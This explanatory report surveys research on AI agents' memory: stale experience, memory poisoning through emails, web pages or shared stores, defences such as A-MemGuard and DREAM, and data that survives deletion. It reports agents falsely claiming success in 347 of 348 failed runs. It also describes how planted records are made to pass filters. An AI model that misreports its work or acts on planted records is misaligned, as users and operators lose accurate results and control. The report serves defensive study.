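| A field or value, described only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| A field or value, listed in the tool's own definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| The meaning of a number, explained in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| The meaning of a number, explained nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Outdated experience left agents worse off than novices in every row. The last row shows most clearly why agents shouldn't give up experience altogether. If the documentation does not explain whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, a novice has to guess, while an agent that learned the answer earlier always succeeds. After the change, the same knowledge leaves that agent 40 percentage points below the novice, a pollution index of about 0.63.

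Where only the documentation listed the fields, every novice agent looked them up before making a change, but at most 6 per cent of experienced agents still did so in any of these settings. One GLM agent noticed that a field was missing from the current definition and used it anyway, reasoning: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." When the documentation was complete, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

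Agents did worse as they accumulated outdated experience, with 46 per cent succeeding after one earlier task and only 26 per cent after ten. The effect also depended on where the experience was stored. Compared with valid experience, outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when the earlier task was still in the context, by 27 when the agent had written a memory file, and by 20 when it retrieved notes from that file. Agents working from notes looked things up more often, though Xu and colleagues did not test why.

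### Labels, instructions and checks

They then tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions at the start of the context, and a dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, meanings not documented | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
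| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
| The same instruction in the user's request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Service returns what it has stored | 79% | 4.6 | – | – |
| Instruction to read the result back and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

The version label barely helped, even though it came with a notice that the service had changed. The standing instruction to read the documentation did harm, because 98 per cent of agents obeyed it in the earlier task and only 4 per cent in the later one. When the request itself included the same sentence, every agent read the documentation. Nearly all of them succeeded if it contained the answer, but they repeated the old mistake if it didn't.

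Reading the result back was the only remedy that helped substantially in both settings. An agent with valid experience needs roughly three model calls, and this remedy took more than twice as many. Some of the extra calls repaired errors, so checking a result that turns out to be correct should take fewer, but Xu and colleagues did not measure that.

Xu and colleagues also found, almost by accident, what may be an easier way to get agents to check. When they replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, which ended by reading the result back, 84 per cent of agents copied that step and 88 per cent succeeded. When the written history left out the step, 58 per cent succeeded. They present this as a warning about artificial test histories. It also suggests that a stored procedure should include a check, since agents that copy the procedure would copy the check too.

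### Choosing which records to check

An agent with thousands of records cannot verify all of them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave agents six one-line memories and let them look up the sources of two. One memory prohibited reusing a discount that had driven customers away. A newer record had withdrawn the prohibition, and an agent that looked up the memory's source would find that record. Then a competitor cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

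The six models in the main test, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up the source containing the correction in only about a fifth of the runs. They obeyed the prohibition in 77 per cent of the runs where it was out of date. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to fetch the right source, the models followed the current record in 145 of 150 decisions, up from 34.

Adding the date of the newest source to each memory did not noticeably change which memories the agent looked up. In a related test, a one-sentence rule did change the lookups by telling the agent to prefer memories that state a limit on an action it was considering. This raised up-to-date decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the outdated memory in that test stated such a limit. The rule would not lead an agent to the reset advice, which recommends an action instead of forbidding one.

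Another option is to check each record before the agent uses it, which is practical when the evidence is easy to access. GitHub's Copilot programming assistant checks its memories about a code repository against the current code before using them, and lets them expire after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). This check can show whether a function still exists, but not whether a past action, such as resetting the database, was a good idea.

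### What it costs to keep the record

Since the record remains in the store, a wrong judgement about it is easy to reverse. An operator who finds a filter too strict can loosen it, and the records are available again at once. The user with the broken leg will probably go back to cycling, and an assistant that had deleted the memory of the commute would have to learn it again. *PACMI* (2026), which tracks how memories depend on one another, notes that a stale memory may no longer support a decision but can remain valid as history.

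In exchange for keeping the record, the agent has to handle it correctly every time the cue comes back, as the strictest standard of recovery requires. If each use succeeds 91 per cent of the time, as with the read-back instruction, and failures are independent, the chance of 20 uses without a failure is about 15 per cent. Every use also requires extra model calls for as long as the record is active.

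Reading back also happens after the action, so it helps only if the agent can still fix the mistake. An agent can add missing guests to a meeting, but if the shop agent inspects the database after a reset, the day's orders are already gone. When an agent can't undo an action, it has to check beforehand, for instance by searching the error log for a network fault. Xu and colleagues' experienced agents rarely made such checks unless the request told them to.

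## Can an agent weaken memories that an attacker has planted?

Later checks may catch an agent's own mistakes, but an attacker tries to word a false record so that it passes them. In memory poisoning, the attacker can get the agent to write this record itself while it handles a web page, an email or an ordinary request, without breaking into the database. For example, an email could lead the shop agent to store a false bank account for its supplier. The false record has no effect until the next invoice is due, perhaps weeks later, when the agent retrieves the account number and treats it as something it already knows.

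The delay comes from when the system writes and reads memory. In the model behind *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the system writes to the store when a session ends and reads from it before the next one starts. A planted record can therefore act through memory only in a later session, when the original email is no longer in the context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting the record looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one planted record can affect all the agents that share a store.

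### How often planted records act later

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured both steps with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases. In each case, an agent did a routine task, such as summarising a file, using material that contained harmful text. The researchers then checked whether the harmful content was in the memory store. In a separate session, they made a related request and checked whether the record changed what the agent did. They tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

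| Average over the types of attack | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that put a harmful record in the store | 34% | 67% |
| Stored records that changed the agent's later behaviour | 17% | 65% |
| Attempts that succeeded at both steps (calculated) | 5% | 43% |

Hermes stores information more freely than OpenClaw, and it loads its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Agents tend not to search their memory, which makes a good store less useful but probably protected OpenClaw here.

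The researchers tested email, chat and web pages by placing the harmful text directly in the prompt, labelled as external data, so real attacks may succeed more or less often. But commercial assistants are also vulnerable. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about a user, which could influence later conversations.

Filters that screen what an agent reads stop only some of these attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four filters that look for hidden instructions. The best one caught 68 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless texts. It caught 84 per cent of the attacks with detectable signs, such as an explicit instruction to remember something, but only 42.5 per cent of those that looked like ordinary facts or past tasks. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. Some planted records will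 therefore reach the agent's memory, and the agent has to deal with them there.

### Outnumbering the planted records

Honest records already in the store give some protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a hospital-records agent with one memory store shared by all staff. The attack aimed to make the agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data, which could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time when the store held no other records, and 6.67 per cent when the store already held six honest records, two of them about the same patient. Against a small Llama model, the success rate fell from 53 per cent to zero.

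The agent retrieved the three records whose text was closest to the question, compared letter by letter. The planted records also mentioned the second patient's number, so legitimate records about the first patient matched a plain question better and filled the three places. The planted records were still in the store, however, and the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 20 per cent of the time when the agent retrieved five records and 38 per cent when it retrieved ten. In the last case, the store had started with six legitimate records and received four planted ones, so the agent was retrieving nearly everything it had.

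Even then, the attack failed more than half the time, presumably because the honest examples in the context also influenced the model. But this test covered only one question about one pair of patients. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the millions of records in a real hospital to make the attack much harder. However, only records that resemble the question compete with the planted one, and a newly admitted patient may have no such records.

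### Trust that fades with age

The researchers also built a defence that gives every new record a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model judges whether the agent's code is safe and relevant. The program compares the agent's answer with the correct one in the dataset and looks for phrases typical of the attack. It stores only records with high enough scores. Each score then falls as the record ages, and the retrieval program skips records whose scores have dropped below a threshold. The researchers hypothesised that planted records would lose trust over time and the store would recover on its own.

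Neither of the two runs tested this. With GPT-4o-mini, the program rejected all 23 candidate records, including the honest ones, and scored none of them above 0.4. The store stayed empty, which kept out planted records but also deprived the agent of every benefit of having a memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the program accepted 82 of 151 records, 54 planted and 28 honest, and gave each a perfect score of 1. In a simulation, a retrieval threshold of 0.5 removed none of the 82.

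A better threshold would not have solved the problem, because every score in both runs was either exactly 1 or no higher than 0.4, and any threshold between those values would have given the same result. Waiting would not have helped either, because trust in a planted record falls at the same rate as trust in a legitimate one of the same age.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that their defence measured the model's confidence rather than safety. They suggest checking high-trust records against an outside source, such as a patient database that the agent cannot change.

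### Comparing records with one another

A system can also look for records that disagree with the rest. A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), retrieves several related records, has the model reason separately from each one, and treats a line of reasoning that departs from the others as a sign of attack. It then stores a lesson about the detected attack. If three records lead the shop agent to pay the supplier's usual account and a fourth leads it to pay a new one, the fourth would stand out.

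*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95 per cent of attacks and slows the system by about 15 per cent. The designers of a competing system measured much weaker protection from A-MemGuard on some tasks (see the results below).

Consensus works only if most of the records it compares are genuine, and it compares only the few that the agent has retrieved. If the agent retrieves four records, three planted ones form a majority, however large the store is. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records, but fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent ones. If the agent retrieves only one record, there is nothing to compare it with, so a version that *MemForm* (2026) adapted for its benchmark skips the check.

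Legitimate corrections can also look like attacks. When a supplier moves, the first record of the new address differs from every older one. A rule that favors the consensus among records would tend to keep the outdated address until several new records supported the change.

### How DREAM weakens suspicious records

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* describes a defence called DREAM, which judges memory records by their embeddings and doesn't need their text. It lowers the retrieval weights of records that look suspicious, mostly while the agent is idle. The idea comes from research on human memory, which suggests that a weak reminder can make an unwanted memory unstable, so that it fades unless something reinforces it.

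Each cycle has five steps. The constants below are the ones the designers used for a hospital-records agent.

1. The program adds small random noise to every record's embedding.
2. It gives each record a stability score, R, which is the sum of three terms. The first is the cosine similarity between the original embedding and the noisy one. The second is higher if the noisy embedding is closer to its original than to the average of the whole store. The third, which the designers call semantic coherence, is e^(2 × (similarity − 1)), where the similarity is the first term.
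3. It calculates a threshold equal to the average R minus 0.8 standard deviations.
4. It updates each record's suspicion score, s. If R is below the threshold, the program adds the distance between R and the average to s, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise it halves s.
5. It updates the retrieval weight. A record is reinforced if its R reaches the threshold and its usefulness, c, is above 0.5, in which case its weight moves 60 per cent of the way towards 1. All other records decay.

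For a record that decays, the new weight is

w × e^(−λ), where λ = 0.4 × (1 + 10s) × (1 − c)

A record's usefulness is a running average, between 0 and 1, of the credit it earns when it is retrieved for successful tasks. The table shows what happens to a record with a starting weight of 1 if s and c stay constant.

| Record | s | c | Weight after one cycle | After five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
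| Fully suspect, no record of usefulness | 1 | 0 | 0.012 | Practically 0 |
| Unsuspected, no record of usefulness | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.135 |
| Fully suspect, highly useful | 1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Unsuspected, highly useful | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, λ is 0.4 × 11, or 4.4, and e^(−4.4) is 0.012, so one cycle is enough to push such a record below almost any competing record. In the second row, λ is 0.4, so a genuine record that nobody has needed yet loses a third of its weight per cycle. The designers' settings list ten iterations for each forgetting step. If each iteration is a full cycle, a single step would leave this record with under 2 per cent of its weight. The melanoma patient's gene mutation, which the agent rarely looks up but always needs, would fade in the same way.

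The third row shows the opposite weakness, because success protects even a fully suspect record. If the agent acts on a planted record and nobody notices the harm, the task may count as a success and the record earns credit. The designers describe this loop as a danger of poisoned memory, but their usefulness score depends on the same success signal, so it needs a strict judge of success as much as deletion by usefulness did.

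Retrieved records also share the credit for a task, in proportions that add up to 1. If four records match a question about equally well, each gets at most about 0.25, which is too little to raise its running average above 0.5. Reinforcement therefore favours records that regularly match much better than the others retrieved with them.

### Results against known attacks

The designers tested DREAM against two published attacks. AgentPoison plants records that take effect when a certain phrase appears in a request, and MINJA plants records through requests an ordinary user could make. The tests used hospital data from two collections, eICU and MIMIC-III, and general-knowledge questions from StrategyQA. The table shows results with GPT-5.4-mini. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, followed by the agent's accuracy on harmless questions.

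| Task and attack | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, AgentPoison | 100% / 70.83% | 65.24% / 73.85% | 2.14% / 85.03% |
| MIMIC-III, AgentPoison | 100% / 54.55% | 12.12% / 53.94% | 0% / 62.34% |
| StrategyQA, AgentPoison | 60% / 26.20% | 7% / 47% | 0% / 61.20% |
| eICU, MINJA | 90.71% / 69.52% | 14.44% / 58.29% | 1.60% / 77.01% |
| StrategyQA, MINJA | 90.80% / 28.50% | 68.57% / 20.38% | 12% / 58.40% |

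DREAM also answered a batch of ten questions in less than half the time A-MemGuard took, with 38 per cent fewer tokens, because it does not use a language model to examine every retrieved record.

The strictest standard of recovery requires testing with the original cue. The AgentPoison tests meet this requirement because they measured success when the phrase that triggers the planted record was present. They do not show full recovery, because the designers compared DREAM with poisoned agents and other defences but not with an agent whose store had never been poisoned.

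The gain in accuracy on eICU is less certain than the fall in attacks. DREAM's two figures correspond to 4 and 159 out of 187 questions, but no whole number out of 187 gives 70.83 per cent. That figure is exactly 17 out of 24. If the undefended agent answered only 24 questions, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 51 and 85 per cent. (The designers say they averaged several trials, which could also produce an odd percentage.)

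The accuracy of 85.03 per cent was also the highest for any setting tested on this task. Other settings gave 64 to 82 per cent, sometimes less than the undefended agent's accuracy. Attack success was 2.14 per cent at a base decay rate of 0.6, rose to about 99 per cent at 0.7 and 0.8, and fell back to about 2 per cent or less at 0.9 and 1. A gradual change in how fast records fade should not cause such swings, so the results may vary a good deal from run to run.

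### What the noise can detect

DREAM assumes that planted records are more fragile than honest ones when noise disturbs their embeddings. Whether the first term of the stability score can show this depends on what it measures. For an embedding of length L with d numbers, and noise with a standard deviation of σ in each, the similarity between the original and the noisy version is roughly

L / √(L² + dσ²)

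The result depends on the embedding's length but not on its direction, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. Yet the direction determines which questions a record matches.

When embeddings have 768 numbers, a common size, and σ is 0.05, the formula gives about 0.59 for every embedding of length 1. In the many systems that scale all embeddings to the same length, differences in the first term would be due to chance and would not help identify planted records. If lengths differ, longer embeddings score as more stable, and one of length 10 would score 0.99. The test would then separate planted records from legitimate ones only if the two groups happened to differ in length.

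The coherence term adds no information, because it is calculated from the first term alone and always ranks the records in the same order. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* reports that planted and honest records overlapped heavily on the first term but separated clearly on the coherence term. This should not be possible, because rescaling can make an existing gap look wider but can't separate groups that overlap.

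That leaves the comparison with the average of the store, which does depend on direction. It gives lower scores to records near the average. A planted record that resembles the agent's usual questions might well be among them, but so might a legitimate record that is useful for many of those questions.

The noise does matter in some way, since attack success on eICU was 99.47 per cent without it. But success was still only 2.14 per cent when the amplification factor was set to 0, so that suspicion no longer sped up decay. The suspicion score therefore seems unnecessary, at least on this task. The threshold may provide most of the protection by limiting which records can be reinforced.

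The threshold is relative to the store's own average, so some records always fall below it, even when there is no attack. If the stability scores follow a bell curve, about 21 per cent of the records in a clean store would look suspicious in each cycle.

### Many planted records and attackers who adapt

The designers also assume that only a small share of the store is malicious. They planted four records in their main tests, and DREAM still allowed fewer attacks than the other defences when they planted 64.

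A simplified calculation suggests why the threshold can tolerate many. Suppose that all honest records have one stability score, all planted records have a lower one, and a share p of the store is planted. The planted records lie below the average by a fraction 1 − p of the gap between the two scores, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) of that gap. The program flags the planted records if

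1 − p > 0.8 × √(p(1 − p))

This holds until p reaches about 61 per cent. An attacker would have to plant most of the records in the store, whereas A-MemGuard's consensus can fail when most of the few records retrieved are planted. But the calculation assumes that the score separates the two groups.

An attacker who knows about DREAM could try to make planted records pass its test. The designers acknowledge this, but argue that the attackers in current research cannot see a defender's internal checks. This is weak protection now that the formulas are public, especially if the agent uses an embedding model that anyone can download. Both attacks in the tests existed before DREAM, so the results show how well DREAM works against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

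### Trust from content and trust from origin

An attacker who plants a record chooses its words, and can therefore manipulate anything the system infers from them. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory that stores each fact as a set of possible values with probabilities. Each new report shifts the probabilities according to how reliable the report seems. At first, a language model judged reliability from the wording, so "confirmed" counted for more than "I think". This worked well when confident speakers were right, but the model gave false reports in an authoritative tone an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged ones.

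Singh wrote these false reports himself and graded them with his own system, so this does not show that a particular product would fail. It does show why wording is a poor basis for trust. He therefore added a limit based on provenance:

reliability = the lower of (trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording can no longer give a report more weight than its source deserves. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, and an attacker then sent false reports through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won.

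| How the memory decides | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent value wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability limited by source | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The update rule explains why sending many false reports did not help the attacker. If a fact has two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r). At 0.5 this factor is 1, so reports change nothing, however many there are. At 0.6 it is 1.5, so 22 false reports outweigh four honest ones with a reliability of 0.9. Singh found that the protection held up to a trust of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. Below 0.5, a report lowers the odds of the value it supports, which is hard to justify when the source is only unknown, not known to be unreliable.

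Provenance works only if it survives every step between the original source and the record. When a trusted tool passed on the attacker's reports and the memory gave them the tool's level of trust, the attack succeeded every time. The attack failed when the reports kept the low trust level of their original source. Singh simulated this source tracking but did not build it, and he assigned the trust levels by hand. *MemLineage* (2026) describes the same difficulty with summaries. When a model summarises a poisoned document, the summary is genuine, and nothing in its text distinguishes it from a harmless one.

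The limit also blocks true corrections from sources with low trust. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent. The email about the supplier's new address is one such correction. The shop agent might reject a false bank account sent by email, but it would also reject the true address unless it could confirm the change another way, such as by phoning the supplier.

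Nor does provenance help with the reset advice, whose origin is as trustworthy as that of any other record the agent has made itself.

### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Almost everything an agent remembers is harmless, so a defence mostly checks records that pose no threat. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four simple defences on ordinary conversations from LoCoMo, with no attack. The first defence searched for suspicious phrases, and the second blocked text that did not come from the user. The third used a language model to check each turn before storing it, and the fourth used the same model to check each record after retrieval. Each version of the agent answered 255 questions in each of three runs.

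| Defence | Honest items blocked | Change in accuracy, in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 | 0% |
| Source check | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 | 0% |
| Model check before storing | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | +4.7 | 1.5% |
| Model check after retrieval | 169 of 7,650 records (2.2%) | +0.6 | 3.0% |

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, although the study could have missed a loss of a point or two. Bhowmik does not treat the gain of 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts from later ones, and even defences that blocked nothing changed the score for one conversation by up to nine points. The source check could not have blocked anything, because the program treated every turn as coming from the user. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the drawbacks of checking provenance. Singh's test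 with honest corrections is better evidence.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure how often a defence withholds information. The check after retrieval removed at least one record for 14.9 per cent of the questions. In a sample of 50 removed records, only two had content that justified removal. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, though a correct answer became wrong in only three of these cases. The model received each record without the question or the record's source conversation, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both.

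In an earlier version of the study, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with this check, but the answers with the check came from a different language model than the answers without it. Changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. A fair comparison of defences keeps the rest of the agent the same.

Defences can interfere much more with harmless tasks when an agent uses tools. Bhowmik cites a test of defences against hidden instructions in which one detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69 to 41.5 per cent.

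The acceptable rate of false removals depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one in 10,000 retrieved records is planted, and a filter catches it but also drops 2.2 per cent of the honest ones. The agent then loses about 220 honest records for every planted one it removes. This is a reason to lower the weights of suspect records or ask for confirmation rather than delete them, at least where a mistaken removal would matter.

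### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Nobody seems to know how often attackers poison agents' memories in practice. Dash and colleagues mention real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, and cite security researchers for all three, including teams at Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Singh notes that OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, includes memory poisoning in its list for AI agents. This suggests that security specialists take the threat seriously and that commercial products are exposed to it, but it does not establish how frequent or harmful the attacks have been.

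## What is left after a memory is deleted?

Once an operator knows that a record is false or planted, the obvious remedy is to delete it. By then its content may have spread. Suppose the shop's operator deletes "If the tests fail, reset the database" three months after the agent wrote it. In a typical system, the advice could be in all of these places:

| Where the advice is | How it got there | After the operator deletes the record |
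|---|---|---|
| The record | The agent wrote it after the first reset | Retrieval skips it, but its text may remain in the database file |
| Its embedding | The program calculated it for searching | Often still in the index, marked as deleted |
| The task log | The program saves every session | Unchanged |
| A monthly summary: "Resets fix most test failures" | The model condensed the month's records | Unchanged |
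| A rule: "Reset first, investigate later" | The model generalised from the summary | Unchanged |
| The write-up of the second reset | The agent followed the record and noted the result | Unchanged |
| Last night's backup | The operator backs up the store | Unchanged until a newer backup replaces it |
| The warehouse agent's store | The two agents share lessons | Unchanged, and perhaps out of the operator's reach |

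The rule may do more harm than the record did, because it no longer mentions failing tests and could apply to any fault.

The operator's reason for deleting a memory determines which leftovers matter. Mistaken advice does harm only if an agent can still retrieve it in some form. If the record contains a secret, such as a door code, text left in a file also matters, because someone could steal the file.

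### Copies the model wrote itself

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured both kinds of leftovers. They added 71 invented secrets to the LoCoMo conversations, such as a door code and a building manager's name. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote summaries and facts after each session, and copied 60 of the secrets word for word into at least one summary or fact. The researchers then deleted the original messages and assumed an attacker had every file and all current encryption keys.

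After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. In another version, each message had its own encryption key, which the program destroyed when it deleted the message. This made the remains on disk unreadable, but the attacker still recovered 67 secrets from the summaries and facts. A secret counted as recovered even if a surviving summary revealed only its topic.

They also tried the delete command in Mem0. Mem0 wrote 11 memories from six messages, and the command removed the three that matched the topics to be forgotten. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in Mem0's files. One reason is that the delete command writes the old text into a history table. This would be harmless for the reset advice, since the agent doesn't search that table, but it defeats the purpose of deleting a door code.

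Ding and colleagues say that most forgetting in the 435 works they cover changes what an agent retrieves without erasing what it has stored. Decay only lowers a record's weight, and manual deletion removes the entry the user can see but usually leaves the summaries and embeddings made from it. Copies can also survive in logs, cached prompts, shared memories and learned skills. They cite a benchmark on which current systems scored 3 per cent when a change had to reach the records that depended on it.

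They also point out that deletion conflicts with auditing. A log that nobody can alter is ideal for finding out where a bad record came from, but nothing in it can be deleted on request. When summaries no longer record their sources, nobody can tell which of them to delete.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, by deleting or correcting a source, or changing a tool it described. Between 70 and 94 per cent of the affected items stayed in use. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of 50 long dialogues in which users ask an agent to forget something, also found that deleted information could still be retrieved.

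### Telling the model not to use it

An agent can also obey a request to forget without removing anything. *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that marks the matching facts as expired but keeps their text. It also stores the request and shows it to the model before each answer, with a rule never to rely on those facts.

The assistant chose the right reply to 78.1 per cent of questions about things the user had asked it to forget. MemOS, another memory system, scored 61.3 per cent and Mem0 scored 11.8. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Mem0's lower score suggests that it usually led the model to choose a reply that used the forgotten information. Yang and colleagues developed their assistant on other questions from the same benchmark, which probably widened its lead.

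Unlike deleting a single entry, a standing rule that tells the model to ignore a fact also applies to derived copies, such as a mention in an old summary. But this is closer to revocation than to deletion, because anyone who obtains the store can still read the fact, along with a note that the user wanted it gone.

### What users can ask for

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The right would cover a customer's door code, but not the reset advice, because that isn't about any person. Ameur and colleagues argue that the hard part for an agent is erasing what the system inferred from a message, rather than the message itself.

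*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says a deletion request should cover the conversation history, the memory store and its summaries, cached answers and embeddings, and stop at the model parameters. The book therefore advises against training a model on data that may have to be deleted. It also warns that deleting a record achieves little if the model can infer the same fact from what remains.

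Ding and colleagues compared the memory controls that assistant makers describe in their public documentation. ChatGPT users can view and delete saved memories, switch memory off, or hold temporary chats. However, deleting a saved memory, a chat, a file and the data in a connected app are separate operations, so a user who does only one may leave the same fact stored elsewhere. Microsoft's Copilot lets users ask what it remembers and remove items. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps its memory in files that users can edit directly.

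These controls let people remove the memories they can see, but the documentation rarely shows which other memories came from a deleted one. Ding and colleagues did not test what the products do internally. Users may also not know what to look for. The survey cites an audit of real memory stores in which the system had created 96 per cent of the 2,050 entries without the user asking.

### Restoring an earlier snapshot

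An operator who can't find every copy of a bad record can restore the whole store to a point before that record was written. Suppose record 400 in a store of 1,000 is bad. Restoring a snapshot taken just before it keeps 399 records and discards record 400 and the 600 written after it. If the system takes a snapshot only after every 100 records, the last clean one has 300 records, and the operator loses 700.

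A rollback can be done without knowing which records influenced which. It removes all the later summaries and rules in the store, including any that nobody would have guessed were connected to record 400. For the same reason, it is the better choice if an attacker has planted many records since a known date. But most of the 600 later records may be sound, and some may have corrected earlier errors that the rollback would restore.

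Restoring a memory store from a snapshot undoes any deletions made since the snapshot was taken. If a shop deleted record 120 at a customer's request after taking the snapshot, the restored store contains record 120 again. The operator therefore has to keep a list of deletion requests outside the snapshot and apply them again after restoring it.

Restoring an agent's memory from a snapshot does not undo the agent's actions outside the memory store. If the agent paid an invoice after the snapshot, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. Ding and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a language model may word the same request slightly differently after a restart, so the receiving service treats it as a new order. The remedy they describe is to log every irreversible action and reuse the logged result.

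Of the 27 works with some form of rollback, some restore a stored fact, some undo a half-finished task, and a few deal with outside effects such as payments. None of the works in the survey reports how often recovery succeeded after a store had become corrupted, or what resources it required. In a small test of their own, Ding and colleagues ran three simple stores that kept all the text they received. The agents could identify whether a value had been deleted, but failed to log the rollback of an outside action.

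### Removing only the descendants

If the program recorded which records the model was reading each time it wrote a new one, an operator can follow these links forward from record 400 and remove only its descendants. Suppose the model reads four earlier records, chosen at random, whenever it writes a new one. Record 401 then has a 1 in 100 chance of descending from record 400, and the chance is higher for later records because descendants accumulate. By the time the store has 1,000 records, record 400 and its descendants number about 35 on average. Removing them leaves 965 records, compared with 399 after the rollback.

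If the model reads ten records each time, the average rises to about 350, and removal by descent keeps only about 250 more records than the rollback. Real retrieval isn't random, so the descendants would tend to cluster around one topic, but the number of records the model reads still matters a great deal.

What is left after a deletion also depends heavily on what counts as a link between memories. Ameur and colleagues compared two rules in a run with a smaller model and 35 secrets. Under the strict rule, a new memory descends from everything the model could see when writing it, and under the looser rule, only from the three items with the most similar embeddings.

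| Method | Secrets recovered, of 35 | Items erased |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 35 |
| Separate key for each message | 22 | 35 |
| Links to the three most similar items | 3 | 56 |
| Links to everything the model could see | 0 | 526 |

The looser rule missed secrets that the model had included in a summary about something else. The strict rule can't miss these, but it also erases unrelated memories just because the model wrote them while the message was in its context.

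Their system also extends deletion to backups by encrypting every memory under a key calculated from the keys of its sources. When the operator deletes a message, the program destroys the information needed to calculate that message's key, so the keys of all its descendants can no longer be calculated either. The program doesn't have to find the descendants, and encrypted copies in old backups become unreadable at the same moment. This also eases the conflict between deletion and auditing, because an unalterable log can keep encrypted text that nobody can read. The log would still show how many memories descended from the deleted one.

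### How much the strict rule erases

A memory survives only if the operator forgets none of the messages behind it. If the model wrote it from f messages, and the operator forgets a random share p of all messages, the chance that the memory disappears is

1 − (1 − p)^f

This is about 4 per cent when p is 1 per cent and f is 4, and 63 per cent when f is 100. Session summaries have a high f because the model also reads older summaries, each with its own sources. In the run with the 7-billion-parameter model, f averaged 181.5 messages, and forgetting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73 per cent of the derived memories.

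The table shows how this affected the agent's answers when it could retrieve only derived memories. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, and they exclude questions whose evidence the operator had deliberately deleted.

| How the model writes memories | Before forgetting | After forgetting 1% of messages | After rewriting the lost memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a whole session and older summaries | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
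| From four messages at a time | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

Rewriting the lost session summaries from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and fully restored the score. Writing memories from four messages at a time largely avoided the problem and gave better answers even before any deletion. Larger models may condense long sessions with less loss, so the advantage before deletion could shrink.

Existing products are not designed this way. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts new facts, so almost everything it writes soon after a bad message counts as a descendant. When Ameur and colleagues applied the strict rule to Mem0 and had it forget two of six messages, one of the 11 memories survived. In a run with 60 messages, three of 130 survived.

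Finer links could reduce these losses. *LMLineage* (2026) traces each sentence the model writes to its sources, and estimates, for example, that one answer came 72 per cent from the user's prompt and 28 per cent from the model's own knowledge. In a demonstration, an operator used these links to remove sentences in a draft memory that merely repeated the agent's standing instructions, and kept the facts about the user. Tests of how well this works were still under way. Any such estimate can also be wrong in the way the looser rule was, by giving too little credit to a source that mattered. (*MemLineage* likewise estimates how much each record influenced a new one, but uses the links to block sensitive actions rather than to delete.)

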